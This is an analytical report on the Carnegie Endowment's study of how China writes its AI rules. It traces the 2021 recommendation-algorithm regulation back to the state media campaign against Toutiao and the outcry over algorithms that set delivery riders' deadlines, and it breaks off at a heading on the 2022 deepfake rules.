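# The Carnegie Endowment's research on China's AI rules and on international AI institutions

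## Carnegie's AI work and its method for studying Chinese rules

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank in Washington that studies foreign policy and international security. Its scholars' work on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly covers how China makes its rules for the technology and what kind of international bodies could assess or govern it. China is an obvious subject because its regulators wrote some of the world's first binding national rules on AI between 2021 and 2023. These rules first covered the software that picks what people see in a news feed, then faked video and chatbots.

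The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the endowment in 1910 with a gift of $10 million, hoping to "hasten the abolition of war" (Carnegie Endowment, *Our Story*). It now has more than 200 experts, offices in Washington and California, and centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and East Asia (Carnegie Endowment, *Who We Are*). In June 2026 it named Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025, to succeed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as president (Carnegie Endowment 2026), and she took office on September 28. The endowment is a nonprofit that relies on donors, and it takes no institutional positions on public policy. A notice under its publications attributes the views to their authors, so a proposal by one Carnegie scholar does not commit the others.

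Three of Carnegie's research programs deal with AI. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson direct Technology and International Affairs, which also covers cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* overview lists three strands of AI research: the dangers of a race toward advanced AI, AI's role in low- and middle-income economies, and building institutions to govern it. The Asia Program focuses on China, Japan and the Korean peninsula, and its staff study regional risks related to technology, security and weak governance. Stewart Patrick directs the third program, Global Order and Institutions, which designs ways for many states to cooperate. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) working paper from that program examines the trade-offs policymakers face when several arrangements for governing AI exist at once.

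Most of the China research comes from the China AI Initiative, a joint project of the technology and Asia programs led by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer. Its members use Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data to study China's AI policy and robotics industry, and they bring American and Chinese specialists together for discussion, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* description. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not speak for their governments, and was lead writer of a California report on frontier AI policy. Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, part of that time as a correspondent, and then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, according to his *About Matt*. He studies regulations somewhat as a reporter would, trying to find out who put each phrase there.

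### The party-state and its regulators

The ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the Chinese government have separate organs, but these overlap so much that specialists speak of a single party-state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which drafted the country's first binding rules on algorithms and AI, is an example. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office and now also serves as the executive arm of a commission chaired by Xi Jinping, China's president and the party's general secretary. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* entry names its head as Zhuang Rongwen, who is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places the CAC directly under the propaganda department, though not all observers do. Either way, its core business is controlling online content, and its interest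 in algorithms grew out of that.

Internet companies have good reason to answer the CAC's requests for paperwork, because the agency has broad authority and has acted against large companies. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) explains that the CAC has direct authority over TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and over the national computer emergency response team. In July 2021, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, against the ride-hailing firm DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion in a New York share offering. It stopped DiDi from registering new users during the review, an episode described in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022).

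Other ministries also contribute, to differing degrees. The table follows Sheehan's July 2023 paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, which sets out his method. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for content that deep-learning software generates or alters, including deepfakes.

| Body | Main business | Part in the early AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content | Led the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on deep synthesis and the 2023 draft on generative AI |
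| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research and development | Set up the expert committee behind the AI ethics principles of 2019 and 2021; signed neither the 2021 nor the 2022 rules |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry and telecommunications | Co-signed the 2021 and 2022 rules |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Policing | Co-signed the 2021 and 2022 rules |
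| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Competition and consumer markets | Co-signed the 2021 rules only |

The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, and the National People's Congress, its legislature, rank above them. Neither took part in the three regulations, though both would have to pass any national AI law. Sheehan expected the balance among the ministries to shift. The CAC was the natural leader while the subject was online content, but he doubted it could keep leading once regulators turned to self-driving cars, finance or frontier research. MOST stood to gain from that change and from a party reorganization in March 2023, which created a Central Science and Technology Commission that the ministry would reportedly house.

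The word *anquan* (安全), which appears in nearly everything these bodies write, can mean "safety" or "security," depending on the context. In international debate, "AI safety" often refers to extreme risks from very capable systems. A Chinese official who writes about the *anquan* of AI may mean those risks, protecting a model from hackers, or keeping politically sensitive material off the internet. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) translates the word as "safety/security" where the text is ambiguous and chooses one meaning only where the context seems clear.

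Misreading *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security," can seriously mislead a reader. The CAC's first AI rules required providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms. Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights, though in English they could be mistaken for tests of dangerous capabilities. Party leaders had also said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable," in a context that pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. China Media Project is harsher, calling key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety and security "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies." That is a judgment about political values, and Sheehan's caution about the translation applies whether or not one accepts it.

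### Reading the rules backward

Sheehan wrote the 2023 paper to counter two habits he saw in foreign commentary on Chinese AI regulations. Some analysts dismissed the rules as irrelevant, arguing that Xi and the party can ignore them whenever they like. Others used the rules as a political prop. His example is Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, who, in announcing his own plans for regulating AI, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned that a rival must not "write the rules of the road."

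Sheehan accepts that both habits have some basis, but he objects that neither camp looks at what the regulations require. Chinese companies have to build products that comply, and those products keep the resulting defaults when they are exported, such as content controls on a language model in Indonesia or safety features in a self-driving car in Europe. Companies also fund research into ways of meeting the rules, and China produces more AI research than any other country.

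This only partly answers the dismissive camp. It shows that the rules can matter even if they do not bind the party, because they bind companies. But if the party can waive the rules for itself, it can also waive them for a favored company, and nobody can tell from a regulation's text how evenly the CAC enforces it. Sheehan has a second argument that does not depend on enforcement in the same way. A government can use a disclosure form, an audit procedure or a technical standard to censor speech or to check automated decisions for fairness, so regulators in a democracy can learn from China which of these tools are workable while rejecting what China uses them for.

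He calls his method reverse engineering. He starts with the finished regulation and splits it into terms, concepts and specific requirements. He then traces each one back through the writings of officials, scholars, journalists and companies to find out where it came from and who changed it along the way. For instance, he traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to a 2017 party campaign against ByteDance's news apps. The method is partly meant for forecasting, because someone who knows which think tanks and professors influenced the last regulation also knows whose papers to read before the next one.

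Sheehan deliberately limits the paper to national documents whose explicit and primary purpose is to regulate or govern AI or algorithms. That leaves out the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, local rules for self-driving cars, and the many plans meant to promote the industry. He does include a few nonbinding statements of ethical principle, since ideas often appear there first. He says the three regulations led by the CAC need the deepest analysis, and he planned two further papers to trace them in detail.

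Working backward from finished texts can miss proposals that a ministry rejected early, since a regulation contains the ideas that survived. A phrase that appeared in a professor's article before it appeared in a rule is also weak evidence of influence, because both may have taken it from somewhere else. Sheehan partly makes up for these limits by talking to people who work on Chinese policy, but the 2023 overview only summarizes their views, mostly without naming them.

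### The policy funnel

From this tracing Sheehan built a general model of how Chinese AI rules come about. He draws it as a funnel with four layers.

The process usually starts with what he calls real-world roots, meaning a change in technology, business or society that creates a problem for the authorities. For the generative AI rules, these were the leap in language model performance that ChatGPT made visible and the public excitement that followed. Economic and political conditions also belong to this layer because they limit which solutions a regulator can adopt. The officials who had to settle the generative AI draft were under pressure over both China's position in the global AI industry and its prospects for growth.

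The next layer is Xi Jinping and CCP ideology. Sheehan uses "ideology" loosely, for both the party's formal doctrine and its general way of seeing the world. Ideology in this sense determines what kind of problem officials see in an event, such as whether they regard a popular news app as a commercial success or as a threat to the party's power to decide what the public talks about. It also rules out some responses before anyone proposes them.

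Sheehan found no sign up to mid-2023 that Xi was micromanaging China's AI rules. Many outsiders assume that Xi personally makes every important decision, including those on AI, which Sheehan considers one of the most common misconceptions about the subject. Xi does micromanage some policies. He gave feedback on ministry plans for a crackdown on private tutoring, decided to cancel Ant Group's stock market debut after Jack Ma had criticized the government, and publicly tied himself to the "zero COVID" lockdowns. But state media often report it when Xi directs a policy, and they had not done so for AI. The AI regulations also lacked the usual signs of his involvement, a hard line and no compromise on complicated trade-offs, and Sheehan could often trace individual provisions to the work of think tanks and academics.

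Two of these three observations rely on an absence of evidence, which is weak support because China's leadership discloses little. The traced provisions are stronger evidence, although they show only who supplied an idea, not who approved it. Sheehan's conclusion is modest enough to hold despite these limits. He says Xi sets the overall direction and acts as the ultimate backstop. When Xi said in 2018 that China must ensure AI is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable," he gave officials a goal and left the details to them. No ministry would adopt a rule that contradicted his expressed wishes, and if he took a strong interest in AI regulation, he could dictate it.

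The third layer is the "world of ideas," where scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what the problem is and what to do about it. Sheehan emphasizes the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology, a think tank under MIIT whose technical experts have worked closely with the CAC, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which has studied how other countries govern algorithms. He also names scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

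How freely such people can argue depends on the subject. They have almost no freedom to debate the status of Taiwan, but they had a good deal of freedom to debate AI regulation when Sheehan wrote. He suggests this was because much of the subject is technical, nobody anywhere had settled how to regulate AI, and the ministries and state-owned companies had not yet spent decades defending privileges in the field. If he is right, that freedom should shrink as the industry grows and the stakes become clearer.

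Finally, the party and state bureaucracies turn ideas into legal text. Sheehan describes them as interwoven but far from harmonious, with each agency trying to get its own policy adopted higher up. In his reconstruction, the CAC came out ahead on the early AI rules by bringing its favored issues to the CCP Central Committee. Once the committee had approved an issue for regulation, the CAC wrote the draft, often with help from experts attached to other ministries. It then invited those ministries to co-sign the final version, which gave them a stake in the result and gave the CAC more help with enforcement.

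Sheehan says the layers are porous and that regulations "pinball" back and forth between them. The recommendation rules began with the party's worry about news feeds, but while they were moving through the policy community and the ministries, public anger over the treatment of delivery riders led the drafters to add protections for workers. The bureaucracy released the generative AI draft in April 2023, and it went straight back into the world of ideas, where scholars and companies attacked its demands. The order and weight of the layers also change with the issue, and for AI Sheehan places most of the activity in the last two.

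This looseness makes the model realistic but also hard to refute, because if a rule can enter at any point and travel in any direction, almost any history will fit the funnel. The model is most useful as a list of places to look. Its claim that scholars and mid-level agencies do most of the shaping, while the top leadership mostly sets limits, is firmer, and later rules could prove it wrong.

### What the rules are for

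Sheehan finds three main motives behind the regulations. The first is to control information and maintain political and social stability. As evidence, he notes that the party-state began by regulating the uses of AI that affect what people read and watch online. The second, which he thinks foreigners frequently overlook, is to address the harm and disruption that AI brings to ordinary people. His main example is the protections for workers whose schedules and pay an algorithm sets. The academics, journalists and technocrats who contribute to the rules have much the same concerns as their counterparts abroad, but work within tighter political limits. The third motive is to lead the world in AI, which the State Council's 2017 development plan aimed to achieve by 2030. This ambition conflicts with strict content control whenever a rule threatens to slow the industry down.

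He adds a secondary motive, the wish to be seen as a leader in regulating AI, but argues that outsiders greatly overstate it. A government seeking international prestige would be unlikely to have started with recommendation algorithms, a minor theme in the global debate. The 2021 regulation does not contain the term "artificial intelligence," and the term "deep synthesis" was not used outside China. Chinese policy specialists gave a similar account, saying they had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act once it was finished, but it took too long and they had to go ahead without it.

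This argument is persuasive for the first two regulations but explains less about Chinese diplomacy. In October 2023, three months after the paper came out, Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that set out China's principles for the whole world. Beijing evidently wants to influence international rules, but that does not explain why the CAC wrote a regulation covering delivery riders' work schedules.

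### How the rules are built

Sheehan thinks a foreign regulator could study the design features the three regulations share without sharing China's aims. A government can regulate AI through its training data, its computing power, its algorithms, or the behavior of the finished product. China's rules focus mainly on algorithms. Companies file descriptions of their algorithms with the CAC in an algorithm registry, and some have had to make more than five filings for one app because separate algorithms do jobs such as personalizing the feed and filtering content. This focus implies a belief that officials need to understand individual algorithms and may need to intervene in them. The generative AI draft also sets requirements for training data, and it regulates results by requiring a chatbot's answers to reflect "Socialist Core Values," however the developer achieves this.

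A second feature is that regulators reuse their tools. The CAC built the registry for the 2021 rules, so it could require filings to it again in 2022 and 2023 without designing anything new. Sheehan calls such tools regulatory scaffolding. He leaves open whether the information in the filings is very useful to regulators, but thinks collecting it may have some value anyway because officials learn on the job. At early meetings about the filings, CAC representatives reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details," and the companies' staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language.

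The regulations are also vertical, meaning each one covers a particular use of the technology. The EU's AI Act, still pending when Sheehan wrote, is the standard example of a horizontal law, which tries to cover all uses. He treats the two as ends of a scale. Even the Chinese rules cover broad groups of uses. The one on recommendation algorithms, for example, applies to both social media feeds and the software that estimates food delivery times.

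Chinese regulators also work iteratively, issuing a new regulation when an existing one turns out to have gaps. They completed the deep synthesis rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those rules formally covered most generative AI, but the regulators had been thinking of deepfakes. Labeling makes sense for a deepfake video but does little about a chatbot's text. The rules also missed services that run offline. By April, the CAC had released a new draft. This speed leaves companies confused about what they must comply with, which Chinese regulators consider acceptable in a field that changes so fast.

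Sheehan expected China to move from piecemeal AI regulations to a broader law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law for the legislature, and Chinese scholars expected the law to combine the separate regulations into a broader, more horizontal framework. China's internet rules had developed in the same order. Ministries issued narrow regulations through the 2000s and early 2010s, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 then built on them. Sheehan thought AI regulation would follow this sequence faster. He wrote that a draft could appear in late 2023 or in 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision.

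## The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms

China's first detailed regulation on algorithms covers the software that decides what each user of an app sees next, such as a news story, a video or a product. The CAC published a draft on August 27, 2021, and the final version took effect on March 1, 2022. One article covers the pay and rest of workers whose jobs are assigned by an algorithm, such as food delivery riders. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) set out to explain how the CAC, a regulator of online content, came to write a rule about labor. The paper is the most detailed example of his reverse engineering.

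### What the rules require

Much of the regulation is about content. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation of the final text, Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy," which is official language for upbeat material that fits the party's line. That requirement would be hard to turn into code. Article 11 is more practical, requiring companies to set up a mechanism for manual intervention and to show approved material in prominent places such as front pages, lists of hot searches and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate the same lists to sway public opinion or evade supervision, so companies must intervene in their own rankings but only in the direction the party wants.

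The rules let users switch off personalized recommendations, delete the tags an app uses to describe their interests, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. Companies may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, or build algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending.

Article 20, a single sentence on workers, requires companies that dispatch work to protect workers' lawful rights, including pay, rest and vacation, and to "establish and perfect" the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, working time and rewards. It sets no maximum working day and no minimum time for a delivery.

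Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that some of these draft rights would work in practice. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), she used the example of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin chooses a video. Which clips a person watches, and for how long, matters at least as much, and the company could hardly display that in a form anyone would read. She expected users' only real choice would be to turn personalization off entirely, which few would want in an app whose appeal is its recommendations.

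The penalties are also light. Article 31 allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but only for breaches of the articles it lists, and Article 20, the worker provision, is not among them. A separate clause leaves violations of Article 20 to other laws and regulations. This is a gap because many riders are rural migrants without proper contracts, which weakens their position under ordinary labor law.

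### Toutiao and the missing editor

Sheehan traces the regulation starting from its title. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) is unusual enough to search for in state media, and he treats state media coverage as a rough measure of the party's interest in a topic. In 2023 he had dated the phrase to 2017, but in the later paper he finds it between 2014 and 2016, in business and technology articles that used it in passing and appeared only once every couple of months. The number of articles rose in late 2016 and early 2017. Many of the new ones discussed risks, and several attacked one app by name.

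That app was Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a personalized stream of news and other content that ByteDance created in 2012, before it made TikTok. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave an interview to the business magazine *Caijing*. He described Toutiao as a neutral platform that matched people with whatever interested them, high-minded or vulgar, and said he did not want to teach its users any values. When the interviewer suggested that Toutiao was a media company and needed an editor-in-chief, he disagreed.

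Xi had demanded earlier in 2016 that official media serve the party. Zhang probably thought that this demand did not cover a platform run by an algorithm. Soon after Zhang's interview, on December 23, the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, ran an editorial arguing that the age of algorithms had an "even greater need" for editors-in-chief. The editorial did not name Toutiao, so its connection with the interview is an inference, but it rebutted Zhang point by point and used the job title he had rejected.

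The criticism grew through the spring and summer of 2017. From September 18 to 20, the newspaper's website ran three articles, one a day. The first blamed the spread of vulgar content on algorithms that had replaced human editors. The second complained that readers were stuck in an "information cocoon" without other viewpoints. The third accused Toutiao of copyright abuses and called on the government to improve its regulations.

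In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned managers of Toutiao and another app and lectured them for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its social news feed with a "New Era Channel," named after one of Xi's slogans, as the default. In January 2018 ByteDance held an event on algorithmic transparency, where a senior engineer explained how Toutiao worked. State television still ran an exposé of Toutiao's medical advertising in March, and in April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, Neihan Duanzi, which was used for sharing jokes. Zhang apologized publicly and promised to bring his algorithms closer to national values.

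Sheehan treats the complaints as genuine. Misleading medical ads had done real damage. In 2016 a Chinese student died after treatments he had found through an ad on the search engine Baidu. The vulgarity was real too. An employee of a different app told Sheehan that when monthly users dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. But Sheehan thinks the deeper problem was responsibility. Since 1949 the party had largely decided which stories the media featured, and even on early websites it could find the person who had put a story at the top. Toutiao gave that decision to an algorithm that followed each reader's interests, so the party had no editor to hold responsible.

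Counting a phrase in newspapers is weak evidence on its own. Sheehan notes that state media sometimes prepare the ground for a policy and sometimes explain one that officials have already adopted. He thinks the Toutiao articles prepared the ground, but he made that judgment knowing that a regulation followed. To learn how well such campaigns predict rules, one would also have to count the campaigns that led to none. In this case, other evidence supports the link. The CAC, which later wrote the regulation, imposed several of the punishments itself, and the manual intervention required by Article 11 is close to the editor-in-chief that the *People's Daily* had asked for.

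### From punishments to a regulation

Although blocking an app for three weeks frightens its owner, it does not give other companies a standard to follow. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to create a Cyberspace Technical Committee to study AI's role in online content. Several ministries had set up the alliance in 2017 as a body of companies, universities and government organizations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

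The committee chose three subjects for its first year: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of illegal content. For recommendation algorithms, it wrote a pledge for companies to sign, committing them to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture." It also drafted technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the requirements for news had become an official certification. This showed companies where regulation was heading and helped them sell to government buyers, though it did not give them full legal protection.

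Most of this comes from a slide deck that the alliance put on its website in 2020. The deck is a good source for what the committee worked on, but it can't show whether the regulation's drafters took anything from the committee. The pledge does resemble parts of the later regulation, but Sheehan claims only that the committee's work gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. He is more confident that the work is useful for forecasting. Shi Lin, who led the 2019 committee, became head of the alliance's new committee on AI safety and security in September 2023.

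While the committee was at work, the CAC issued its Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem in December 2019. They sorted content into positive, negative and illegal. Platforms had to use their personalization algorithms to present positive material, resist negative material and keep illegal material out. They also had to adjust their systems, by hand where necessary, so that lists of hot topics and top searches were politically acceptable. These provisions already contained much of what Article 11 would later require. They also mentioned users' right to make selections, without specifying what users could select. Recommendation algorithms were a side issue in a long text about undesirable content.

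The COVID-19 outbreak then slowed this work for half a year. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. It was the first party policy document to call for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which it included in a long list of internet law issues. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting both onto the list. This is plausible, but he infers it from the result. The *People's Daily* had been complaining about recommendation algorithms for four years by then, so the Central Committee may not have needed the CAC to point them out.

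### How a draft becomes a rule

Once the outline was ready, the CAC could start writing. It relies heavily on outsiders for the technical and legal details, and Sheehan reports that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation. Some only comment, while others write parts of the text, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. The choice of experts depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus is in charge, because each bureau head has their own contacts. Regulations do not name the responsible bureau, but Sheehan thinks the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted this one. He bases this guess on which bureau is listed as the address for comments on a draft.

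The bureau's text then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, and then to other ministries. The CAC publishes it for comment by companies, outside experts and ordinary citizens. In this case the comment period ran from August 27 to September 26, 2021. A revised version goes around the ministries again. The CAC's leadership approved the final text at a meeting on November 16, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator agreed to it, and the heads of all four agencies signed it on December 31. Most of this process happens in private. Sheehan says the order varies by regulation, though this one appears to have followed it.

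The table shows what changed in the four months between the published draft and the final text. It compares the translation of the final text with DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021).

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Companies must improve dispatch algorithms and ensure workers' rights and interests | The same duties, now naming pay, rest and vacation |
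| Explanations | Users may demand an explanation and a remedy | Companies must explain and bear liability "according to the law" |
| User tags | Users may choose, revise or delete tags; no discriminatory or biased tags | Users may choose or delete tags; no mention of discrimination |
| Clear ranking rules | Companies must make them more transparent | The state encourages companies to do so |
| Competition | No self-preferencing or improper competition through manipulated rankings | A separate article against monopolistic acts and unreasonable restrictions on other providers |
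| Fake news | No specific ban | No algorithmic generation of fake news |
| Highest fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

Sheehan focuses on what the drafters added. He attributes the competition article to the State Administration for Market Regulation, which joined as a co-signatory and was then pursuing the big platforms for monopolistic behavior. Graham Webster, who summarized the changes for DigiChina, drew the same conclusion. The inference is good, but the CAC's draft already had a narrower ban, so the market regulator probably widened it.

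Between August and December, regulators also removed users' explicit right to demand a remedy and the ban on discriminatory tags, and they changed a duty to make rankings clearer into encouragement to do so. All three changes eased the requirements on companies, which had a month to submit comments and presumably had more time to lobby in private. Sheehan does not attribute the changes to anyone.

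### The delivery riders

Article 20 has no obvious connection with any of this. Sheehan discusses it alongside the changes between the draft and final versions, but he later notes that the August draft already contained a worker provision, so its origin must have been earlier. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) had described part of this history before the longer reconstruction appeared.

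By 2020 about six million people in China delivered food, mostly on electric bikes and scooters, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled some 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set the deadline and pay for each trip. As the companies competed for customers with low fees and fast service, they tuned the algorithms to minimize delivery times and couriers' pay.

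Sociologists had noticed the problem well before the public did. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, along with a researcher at Central China Normal University and others, had spent years surveying delivery riders. Sun argued that because the government had only begun to regulate platforms, their algorithms mainly reflected "the logic of capitalism." These scholars drew on American work, such as the anthropologist Nick Seaver's idea of studying algorithms as culture.

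In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ("People") used this research in a long investigation titled "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System." The magazine belongs to a state-owned publishing house but had printed risky material before, including an interview with an early coronavirus whistleblower that censors later removed. Its reporters combined the academic work with dozens of interviews and found that riders ran red lights to avoid heavy fines for lateness, and that the apps recommended routes against the traffic or through walls. One rider said he saw another killed by a bus at an intersection and did not stop because his own order was late.

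The article drew more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month. The day after publication, Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible time," and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem to them. State media joined the criticism, and the television anchor Bai Yansong called on the platforms to treat riders as people and not machines. In January 2021, an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages of 5,000 yuan ($770).

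The government responded in the summer of 2021. On July 7, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month, the market regulator and the CAC led seven agencies in issuing guidance on delivery workers. In the first provision, the agencies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" for deadlines and to adopt a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) that balanced several factors and loosened the time limits. They also asked that riders earn at least the minimum wage and that more of them be covered by insurance schemes. The CAC published its draft, including the worker provision, in August.

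Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan explicitly that the *Renwu* article and the outcry prompted the worker provision. That is stronger evidence than timing alone, and no other causal claim in his account of these rules has such direct support. He does not name the advisers, and scholars who advise governments may like to think that research and journalism change the law, but these advisers were in a position to know.

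It is less clear from the advisers' testimony how the article led to Article 20. By August the State Council had already told platforms to fix these algorithms, and the CAC had just co-led the guidance on the same subject. The CAC's drafters may have been reacting to the outcry themselves or writing down existing government policy, and the advisers' remark is consistent with both. Sheehan's own interpretation is that the CAC took an interest because an agency that monitors and censors online discussion is unusually sensitive to public anger.

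### Why the government acted in 2021

The sociologists had been publishing for years without such an effect, and Sheehan and Du acknowledge that the *Renwu* article came out at a lucky time. A few years earlier, when the government was promoting China's internet companies, officials might have found it too inflammatory. By the fall of 2020 they were turning against the same companies, and criticism of a delivery platform had become welcome. They stopped Ant Group's stock market debut that year and later fined Meituan about $530 million for antitrust violations. Sheehan and Du doubt that any official ordered the article.

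Other specialists start from that crackdown. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Schoenmakers (2021) in *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* that the draft was part of what he called the "Great Rectification," a signal that the platforms were no longer special. He saw the worker provision as part of Xi's shift from growth at all costs toward ordinary people's welfare. Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, told DigiChina that the big platforms had brought the regulation on themselves by expanding unchecked and competing ruthlessly.

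Creemers also explained the delay. Chinese contacts had told him three or four years earlier that the government did not want to stifle a young industry and would regulate once the companies were strong enough to bear it. This seems right for the rules on workers and competition. It fits less well with the rules on content, because the party seems to have been unwilling to wait to control the news. The CAC punished Toutiao as soon as the app became powerful and wrote its first rules on personalization in 2019.

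On content, Creemers largely agreed with Sheehan. He thought the rules filled a gap between censorship, which removes material, and propaganda, which produces it. When there is far more material than anyone can read, the order in which people see it matters most. He doubted that the regulation gave officials much new power, since they had long telephoned media organizations to tell them what to promote, but it did give them a legal basis and a fixed procedure. He also paid more attention than Sheehan to the ambitions of the regulators, who could gain staff, money and prestige from a new field.

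None of this refutes the advisers. A crackdown on platforms explains why the CAC was free to write rules that would cost Meituan money, but not why the drafters put delivery riders into a regulation on news feeds. The *Renwu* article remains the best explanation anyone has offered for that. It is impossible to say whether some other scandal would have led to the same provision a year later.

The riders had less influence than the people who wrote about them. They had been striking more often in the years before the article, and police frequently detained the leaders. Shortly after the Ele.me rider's protest in January 2021, police arrested a prominent labor organizer. Sheehan regards this as standard practice for the party-state, which arrests people who organize without permission while trying to fix their grievances.

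### Whether the riders are better off

Meituan and Ele.me changed their software. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Both companies also had to describe their dispatch algorithms in the CAC's public algorithm registry. According to these entries, Meituan's system calculates four estimates of the delivery time and shows the longest, and Ele.me's does not use the minimum time. Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants* offers a likely reason why a vague sentence with no fine attached had such an effect: China's technology companies are large and powerful, but remain "at the behest of the party-state" in a way that companies elsewhere are not.

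The companies wrote the filings themselves for a regulator, and the filings could be accurate even if the companies had changed very little. A company could shorten all four of its estimates and still truthfully say that it shows the longest. Sheehan says that whether riders' work improved is outside the scope of his paper, but adds that anecdotal evidence suggests they still face grueling and precarious conditions. To answer the question properly, researchers would need the kind of data used in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022), which combined behavioral data on 100,000 riders with interviews with 15. They would need this data from both before and after the rules.

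Later reports on the first few years are mostly discouraging. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* describes the wider guidance that eight ministries issued in 2021 as "widely acknowledged and narrowly implemented," with delivery times still shrinking afterward. It gives no figures for the delivery times, and its accident statistics come from 2017 and 2018, before any of these rules. *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, is more telling. Its list of recent improvements includes a change in late July 2026, when delivery apps in parts of Suzhou began to record the time riders spend at red lights and add it to their deadlines. This is progress, as state media say, but it also means that riders were still losing time at red lights nearly six years after *Renwu* described the consequences.

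In 2026 the government returned to the problem with more detailed demands. In April the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council told platforms to consult trade unions and worker representatives when setting pay and estimated task times, and to carry out regular audits, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Algorithm Governance to Protect Gig Workers* (2026). In October the labor ministry released a 54-article draft on gig workers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* reports that companies would have to explain to workers how their algorithms operate, and that a human would have to review any decision to suspend an account. The 2021 regulation provided for explanations to users, but its article on workers did not mention explanations.

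The draft also moves the subject from the internet regulator, the CAC, to the employment ministry. Creemers had expected the CAC's rules to be a warning of stronger legislation, and the move partly bears that out, though a ministry's rules are still not a law. Analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warned that weak enforcement and financial pressures could limit the draft's effect.

The largest reported change so far came through the official trade union federation. On November 26, 2026, the federation announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale had completely abolished penalties for late deliveries, according to Yicai Global's *China’s National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers*. It had signed agreements with 18 companies covering more than 25 million workers, and planned a second round of talks to make sure local branches and partner firms carried them out. If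 the penalties are really gone, riders no longer have one of their main reasons to run red lights. But they will have trouble enforcing the change on their own. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) says that Chinese workers have no right to form independent unions and can go to prison for organizing.

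## The 2022 deepfake rules and the term "deep synthesis"

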